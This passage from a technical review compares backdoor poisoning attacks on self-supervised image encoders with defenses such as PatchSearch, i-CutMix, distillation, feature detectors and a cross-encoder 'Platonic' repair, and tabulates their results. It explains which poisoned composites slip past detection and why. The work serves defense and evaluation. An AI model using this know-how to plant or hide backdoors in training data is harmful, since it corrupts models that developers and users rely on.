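Patched images can have similar features even when few of them are classified as the target category, and Dai and colleagues used this clustering to mark datasets. The owner adds some poisoned images to a dataset before releasing it. If the owner later suspects that somebody trained an encoder on the dataset, they can send that encoder varied pictures, with and without the patch, and compare the outputs.

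For $n$ pictures without the patch, with outputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the average similarity is

$$S = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(x_i, x_j)$$

The owner calculates $S'$ in the same way for the patched versions. The difference $\Delta = S' - S$ measures how much the patch draws the outputs together, and the owner uses a statistical test to check whether it exceeds a chosen threshold. The calculation doesn't use the target category, so the mark can work even if the classifier never predicts that category.

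Pasting one patch on many pictures makes their features somewhat more similar in any encoder, so Dai and colleagues also tested encoders trained on other datasets. The table gives $\Delta$ for the encoders' features.

| Attack and marked dataset | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | Highest of 12 unmarked encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 0.157 | 0.054 | 0.111 | 0.131 | 0.055 |
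| SSL-Backdoor, ImageNet-100 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Noisy Alignment, CIFAR-10 | 0.545 | 0.136 | 0.558 | 0.378 | 0.103 |
| Noisy Alignment, ImageNet-100 | 0.283 | 0.144 | 0.514 | 0.599 | 0.047 |

Poisoning can affect an encoder even when the attack's success rate is low. The clearest case is MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10. SSL-Backdoor moved about 13% of patched images into the target category, trucks, which is barely above chance, but $\Delta$ was more than twice as high as for any unmarked MoCo v2 encoder. The encoder had learned something about the patch without linking it firmly to trucks.

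On ImageNet-100, SSL-Backdoor had almost no effect on the encoder's features. Dai and colleagues present clustering in the features as a general finding, but here the encoder seems to have barely learned the patch, as one would expect if the patch was too small.

SSL-Backdoor is also an unreliable mark on CIFAR-10. The lowest score among marked encoders was 0.054 and the highest among unmarked ones was 0.055, so no threshold separates the two groups. Noisy Alignment leaves a clear gap between the groups on both datasets.

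### A puzzle in Noisy Alignment's favorable re-run

Dai and colleagues also calculated $\Delta$ from the category labels that later classifiers assign, and reported values between 0.004 and 0.010. These values are hard to reconcile with Noisy Alignment's success rates. Two labels have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If 99% of patched images are assigned to one category, at least 98% of pairs must match. Varied ImageNet-100 pictures without the patch should match only about 1% of the time, so $\Delta$ should be close to 1.

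The two sets of results may come from different classifiers. Dai and colleagues say they judged the attacks at the encoder rather than the downstream classifier, and they list separate accuracies for the two. Their success rates may therefore not come from a linear probe like the one other groups used. That could help explain why Noisy Alignment scored higher in their tests than in its inventors' tests, by about 29 points with BYOL and 35 with SimCLR. The feature measurements still show that the encoders learned the patch well, but the near-perfect success rates need checking with an ordinary linear probe.

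BLTO shows why such a check should include clean encoders. Its success rate in Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs was about 99%, but they found that its trigger resembles the target category so closely that even clean encoders put 80% to 90% of triggered pictures in that category. After they corrected for this, the rate with MoCo v2 was 13.1%. A square of random colors doesn't resemble the target category, so clean encoders rarely put patched images there.

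### A replication that could settle the matter

Researchers can test several possible causes of the disagreement with one pretraining run by varying the probe, the share of labels and the normalization, and by comparing checkpoints if the run saved them. Testing the other possible causes, which are the poison, the pretraining set and the training settings, requires pretraining more encoders.

A useful replication would train MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100 for 600 epochs, save a checkpoint every 25, and give SSL-Backdoor, CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment the same 50-pixel patch and 650 poisoned images. It would run the last two attacks both with and without clean pictures of the target category, making five conditions in all. Four target categories and three repeats of each run would require 60 encoders, plus clean ones for comparison. The 60 encoders would take about 90 days on Saha and colleagues'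 two consumer graphics cards, though a modern cluster would need much less time.

If CorruptEncoder worked only when the clean pictures were missing, Dai and colleagues' explanation would be right. If its success rate rose and fell in both conditions, the length of training would matter more. To explain the gap between 9% and 51% for SSL-Backdoor, the researcher should also train on Saha and colleagues' original poisoned images twice, once with Saha and colleagues' settings and once with Chen and colleagues', and apply the same probe to both encoders.

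## Whether the poison can be found or removed

A square of random colors pasted on a dog is easy to see, but whether a developer comes across one depends mostly on the size of the training set. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a person who looks at 500 randomly chosen training images has a 92% chance of seeing at least one poisoned image. If an attacker hides 650 poisoned images among 940 million Instagram pictures, a person would have to look at about a million for an even chance of seeing one.

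A reviewer who sees a poisoned image may not recognize it, because logos, stickers, watermarks and collages are common on the web. The reviewer would probably become suspicious of the square trigger patch only after seeing it several times. Most proposed defenses therefore use programs to find the poisoned images, weaken the backdoor or check the images that a trained encoder receives.

### Searching for patches that act like a trigger

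Tejankar and colleagues devised PatchSearch, which uses the backdoor to find the poison. The developer doesn't need labels, trusted images or any knowledge of the patch and the target category. The first step is to pretrain an encoder on the poisoned set as usual. The search then works as follows:

1. The program computes the features of every training image and sorts the images into 1,000 clusters. Poisoned images tend to land together because they share the patch.
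2. For a given image, the program finds the region that contributes most to placing it in its cluster. It uses Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of a picture behind a network's output. Grad-CAM normally needs a classifier, so the cluster centers take the place of category weights. The program cuts out the 60-pixel square with the highest values.
3. It pastes this square on 1,000 other images and counts how many of them move to the cluster that the square came from. This count is the image's poison score. The 1,000 test images lie close to the centers of their own clusters, so an ordinary dog's ear should move few of them, while a trigger patch should move many.
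4. To avoid scoring every image, the program scores two random images from each cluster, drops the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeats this until no clusters remain.
5. It takes the squares from the 20 highest-scoring images, pastes them on other training images, and trains a small classifier to tell the results from unaltered images. It then removes every training image that this classifier flags.

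Finally, the developer pretrains a new encoder on the remaining images.

The fourth step scores about 8,000 images, or 6% of ImageNet-100. Each score takes 1,000 passes through the encoder, so the search takes about 8 million passes. By a rough estimate, that is less than a tenth of the computation in a normal MoCo v2 pretraining run, whereas scoring all 127,000 images would take more than a full run. Most of the computation PatchSearch adds is therefore in the second pretraining run.

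### Results on patched photographs

PatchSearch nearly eliminated SSL-Backdoor in Tejankar and colleagues' experiments. They also tested i-CutMix, which pastes a random piece of one picture onto another during training and adjusts the loss to each picture's share of the combined image. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over ten target categories.

| Training method and poisoning rate | No defense | PatchSearch | i-CutMix | Both |
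|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2, 0.5% | 14.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| BYOL, 0.5% | 42.0 | 0.7 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| MoCo v3, 0.5% | 34.5 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| MoCo v3, 1% | 51.2 | 1.5 | 8.8 | 0.8 |

The search found 98% to 99% of the poisoned images with BYOL and MoCo v3. Between 40% and 52% of the images it removed were clean, but it removed so few images overall that clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. At a poisoning rate of 1%, removing the poison also removes almost the whole target category. The number of unpatched images wrongly assigned to that category rose from 15 to 43 out of 4,950, presumably because the new encoder had hardly any images of that category to learn from.

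Running PatchSearch on a clean dataset removed about 6,000 images, more than it removed from any of the poisoned datasets, and lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 69.2%. A large number of removed images therefore does not by itself indicate an attack. Looking at the 20 highest-scoring images is a better test, because at least 96% of these were poisoned when there was an attack. Since the patch is visible, a person can check 20 images in a minute.

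i-CutMix is less thorough, but it raised clean accuracy by about five points with MoCo v2 and MoCo v3. Tejankar and colleagues think it weakens the backdoor by making the encoder rely on the whole image instead of one small region. In a test with Rottweilers as the target, it cut false positives from 1,412 to 268. Pasting black boxes or random noise instead of pieces of pictures hardly helped, with 1,333 and 1,480 false positives. Simply covering parts of the training images is therefore not enough.

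### What PatchSearch assumes

PatchSearch needs an encoder that has learned the backdoor well. The SSL-Backdoor attack was too weak for it to detect in a ResNet-18 trained with MoCo v2, so Tejankar and colleagues ran the search with a MoCo v3 vision transformer and then trained the MoCo v2 encoder on the images left after filtering. A developer can do the same, but doesn't know in advance which training method the attack works best on.

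The size of the square that the program cuts out also matters. The search worked best with squares about 50 pixels wide, the actual width of the patch, but a developer wouldn't know that width. Tejankar and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one whose poison scores vary most relative to their average. In their tests on two categories and two training methods, this rule always picked the best size. PatchSearch depends on the trigger being a compact patch, smaller than the main objects in the pictures.

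The default settings would probably fail on a web-scale collection. On ImageNet-100, a cluster holds 127 images on average, so 650 poisoned images can fill several clusters. With 940 million images, the average cluster would hold 940,000. Even if all 650 poisoned images fell in one cluster, two random samples from it would almost certainly miss them. The developer would need many more clusters or samples, and would also have to pretrain a second time on the whole collection.

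### Composites are harder to find

Zhang and colleagues ran PatchSearch on SSL-Backdoor and on their own attack, CorruptEncoder. It caught 83.7% of SSL-Backdoor's poisoned images but only 37.1% of CorruptEncoder's, although CorruptEncoder was by far the stronger attack. They explain that CorruptEncoder's unrelated backgrounds give the squares containing the patch more varied features.

This explanation fits the way the search works. Both attacks used a 40-pixel patch, so if the program cut out its usual 60-pixel squares, more than half of each square was background. That background comes from pictures of one category in SSL-Backdoor but from hundreds of different scenes in CorruptEncoder, which could pull the test images toward other clusters. The composites may also start out spread over more clusters, or Grad-CAM may highlight the dog instead of the patch.

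Catching 37.1% of the composites would leave about 410 of them in the training set. Zhang and colleagues don't report the success rate after retraining, but CorruptEncoder+ reached 88.4% on the pets task with only 260 patched composites, so the attack would probably still work.

Chen and colleagues did retrain after running PatchSearch on Noisy Alignment, and the attack survived. The search did little better than removing images at random:

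| Training method | Images removed | Share of all images removed (%) | Share of the poison removed (%) | Success rate after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 38,710 | 30 | 46.3 | 61.0 |
| SimSiam | 28,666 | 22 | 49.1 | 77.1 |

Only about one in a hundred removed images was poisoned. The attack's success rates were 84.8% and 97.1% in the main experiments, so a weak backdoor can't explain why the search failed. With MoCo v2, the search left about 350 poisoned images among 89,000. The poisoning rate fell only from 0.5% to 0.4% because the search also removed so many clean images.

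### Copying the encoder on clean images

A developer who has already trained a poisoned encoder can try to remove the backdoor through distillation, which trains a new encoder, the student, to reproduce the features of the existing one, the teacher. If the training images are all clean, the student has no opportunity to copy the teacher's response to the patch. Saha and colleagues proposed this defense, using a distillation method called CompRess.

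They tested it on MoCo v2 encoders with every image of the target category poisoned. Tejankar and colleagues reprint the results next to their own for PatchSearch:

| Defense | Trusted images, as a share of the training set (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | False positives on patched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.1 | 1,683 |
| Distillation | 25 | 44.6 | 38 |
| Distillation | 10 | 38.3 | 45 |
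| Distillation | 5 | 32.1 | 54 |
| PatchSearch | 0 | 49.4 | 50 |

Distillation removed the backdoor even with the smallest set of trusted images, but accuracy fell sharply. Reducing the trusted share from 25% to 5% lowered accuracy by another 12.5 points, and the attack remained almost as weak as it was at 25%. The student has fewer images to learn from, so it fails to copy much of what makes the teacher useful as well as the backdoor.

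Unlike PatchSearch, distillation also works against composites. Zhang and colleagues tested it on CorruptEncoder with trusted images equal to 20% and 5% of the training set. The attack's success rate fell from 89.9% to 1.0% with the larger set and 1.1% with the smaller, while clean accuracy fell from 61.2% to 58.7% and 49.4%, respectively. A clean encoder lost about as much accuracy when distilled, so the loss comes from the defense rather than leftover poison. Chen and colleagues got Noisy Alignment's success rate below 1% with trusted shares of 25%, 10% and 5%, again with a large loss of accuracy.

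This makes sense because the student never trains on a poisoned image, so it doesn't matter how the attacker built them. The difficulty is obtaining the trusted images. On ImageNet-100, 25% means about 32,000 pictures that somebody must check or obtain from a safe source. On the Instagram collection, even 5% would be 47 million. A much smaller share might be enough there, since what the student learns may depend more on the number of pictures than on the percentage, but these experiments all used datasets of the same size.

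A developer can also try to remove the backdoor using the labeled images intended for the final classifier. Tejankar and colleagues fine-tuned the whole encoder on those images instead of training only a linear probe. With MoCo v3, the attack's success rate fell from 34.5% to 13.9%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 70.6% to 72.2%. Fine-tuning takes little extra work for one task, but the developer has to store a separate encoder for every task, and much of the backdoor remains.

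### Detectors

Other programs try to recognize a backdoored encoder or a poisoned image without removing anything from the training set. Chen and colleagues tested four of them:

- DECREE looks for abnormal clustering in an encoder's features.
- SSL-Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger from the encoder and then remove the backdoor.
- DeDe, from 2025, trains a decoder to rebuild the hidden parts of a picture from its visible parts and its features. If a patched teapot has the features of a Rottweiler, the decoder should rebuild it badly.
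- Beatrix compares correlations among an image's features with those found in clean images.

SSL-Cleanse failed to detect either SSL-Backdoor or Noisy Alignment on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results for the other three detectors as AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned example higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Chen and colleagues report ImageNet-100 results only for DECREE and DeDe.

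| Detector | SSL-Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Noisy Alignment, CIFAR-10 | SSL-Backdoor, ImageNet-100 | Noisy Alignment, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| DeDe | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Beatrix | 0.91 | 0.99 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, all three detectors detected Noisy Alignment better than SSL-Backdoor, perhaps because Noisy Alignment changes the encoder's features more, as Dai and colleagues' measurements also suggest. On ImageNet-100, the detectors were close to useless. DECREE scored 0.31, which means it tended to rank clean examples as more suspicious than poisoned ones. A developer could reverse the ranking, but would have no reason to do so without already knowing which examples were poisoned.

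Chen and colleagues attribute the detectors' worse performance on large pictures to the difficulty of detecting attacks in high-dimensional spaces. The patch's size could also contribute, though the patch covers nearly as large a share of an ImageNet-100 picture as of a CIFAR-10 one. Li and colleagues found that poisoned and clean images of the target category overlap, which leaves a detector with no separate cluster to find. This may be another reason, but they measured the overlap on small pictures, so it can't by itself explain why the detectors did worse on large ones.

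Even the best result would be hard to use on a training set. Beatrix caught 96% of Noisy Alignment's poison on CIFAR-10 with a threshold that flags about 5% of clean images. In a training set with 0.5% poison, it would flag about ten clean images for every poisoned one. A developer could discard those clean images without much harm to the model, as PatchSearch's results show, but couldn't treat a flag as evidence of an attack.

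SCAn, a detector designed for supervised classifiers, did worse. With SimSiam on ImageNet-100, it flagged 3.7% of the poisoned images and 4.9% of the clean ones. With MoCo v2, it flagged 26.2% of the poisoned images and 3.0% of the clean ones.

### Comparing one encoder with others

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense based on comparing the features that different encoders produce for the same image. If one encoder gives a patched photograph of a teapot the features of a Rottweiler, while two others give it those of a teapot, the first is probably backdoored. The name comes from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the hypothesis that large encoders trained separately come to represent pictures in similar ways.

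The defense works on each image that the finished encoder receives, so the developer doesn't need the training set or the encoder's internal weights. It passes the image through the suspect encoder and through two trusted reference encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, both of which are publicly available. A small network then processes the features and computes an energy $E$, which is low when the encoders agree:

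$$-E = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos(h_s, h_k) + \beta$$

Here $h_s$ is the processed feature vector from the suspect encoder, $h_k$ is the one from reference encoder $k$, and $K$ is the number of reference encoders. The network learns the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ along with its weights. It trains only on clean pictures and learns to give low energy to sets of features from the same picture and high energy to sets that mix features from different pictures.

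A second network repairs the suspect features. During training, it learns to remove random noise added to features, using the references as a guide. When the defense runs, the network moves the suspect features step by step toward values compatible with the references, and the classifier uses the result. For the patched teapot, this should move the features back toward those of teapots.

Chen and colleagues tested the repair on seven attacks, including SSL-Backdoor, CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment, with an encoder called DINO on the full ImageNet. On average, the repair reduced the attacks' success rate from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on patched images from 0.6% to 66.5%. Accuracy on clean images was 77.5%, slightly higher than without the repair. DeDe, adapted to the same task, lowered the success rate but also eliminated most of the accuracy on clean images.

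The researchers implanted these backdoors by training finished encoders further on small poisoned sets, with an extra loss to preserve the original features, rather than by poisoning the pretraining data. That is why the undefended success rate was close to 100%, even though the same attacks do much worse as data poisoning. The repair may well work on weaker backdoors too, since it doesn't depend on how the backdoor was implanted, but the experiment doesn't test that.

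The paper also proves that, for an ideal energy function, the average energy of mismatched features exceeds that of matched ones by at least the mutual information between the suspect and reference features. Mismatches are therefore easier to detect when the encoders' features normally share more information. However, the proof assumes that mismatched features come from a different picture chosen at random, whereas a backdoor sends patched images to one particular category, which may be close to the true one. For example, a Doberman classified as a Rottweiler would be harder to detect than a teapot classified as a Rottweiler.

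The most serious limitation is the need for trustworthy reference encoders. In a test with four references, the attack's success rate was 0% when all four were clean. With one backdoored, the rate stayed at 0% unless that one was SigLIP2, in which case it rose to 25.7%. It reached 70.3% when both SigLIP2 and DINOv2 were backdoored, and 100% when all four were. Anyone can collect poisoned pictures that an attacker posts publicly, so the same pictures could in principle end up in the training sets of both the suspect encoder and its references.

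A developer who trusts DINOv2 could use it instead of the suspect encoder. The defense makes more sense when the suspect encoder is already in use or is better suited to the task.

### What each defense requires

No defense in these tests removed every kind of poison without extra data, extra training or a loss of accuracy. The success rates in the table come from different attacks and encoders, so they show how much each defense helped in its own test but can't be used to rank the defenses.

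| Defense and attack | What the developer needs | Success rate, before and after (%) | Clean accuracy, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch, SSL-Backdoor with BYOL | A second pretraining run | 42.0, 0.7 | 66.5, 66.4 |
| PatchSearch, Noisy Alignment with MoCo v2 | A second pretraining run | 84.8, 61.0 | Not reported |
| i-CutMix, SSL-Backdoor with BYOL | A change to pretraining | 42.0, 7.4 | 66.5, 67.0 |
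| Localized cropping, CorruptEncoder | A change to pretraining | 89.9, 0.9 | 61.2, 56.3 |
| Distillation, CorruptEncoder | Trusted images equal to 20% of the training set, and a student encoder | 89.9, 1.0 | 61.2, 58.7 |
| Fine-tuning, SSL-Backdoor with MoCo v3 | Labeled images, and one encoder per task | 34.5, 13.9 | 70.6, 72.2 |
| Platonic defense, average of seven attacks | Two trusted encoders, and extra computation for every image | 99.2, 3.4 | Slightly lower, 77.5 |

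Of the options in the table, i-CutMix takes the least work for someone pretraining on scraped pictures, and it is the only change to pretraining that doesn't lower accuracy. However, Tejankar and colleagues tested it only on patches pasted on the target category's own pictures. It might also weaken attacks that use composite pictures, such as CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment, by making the encoder rely less on small regions. But i-CutMix also puts pieces of unrelated pictures side by side, much as those composites do, so its effect on these attacks is hard to predict without running them.
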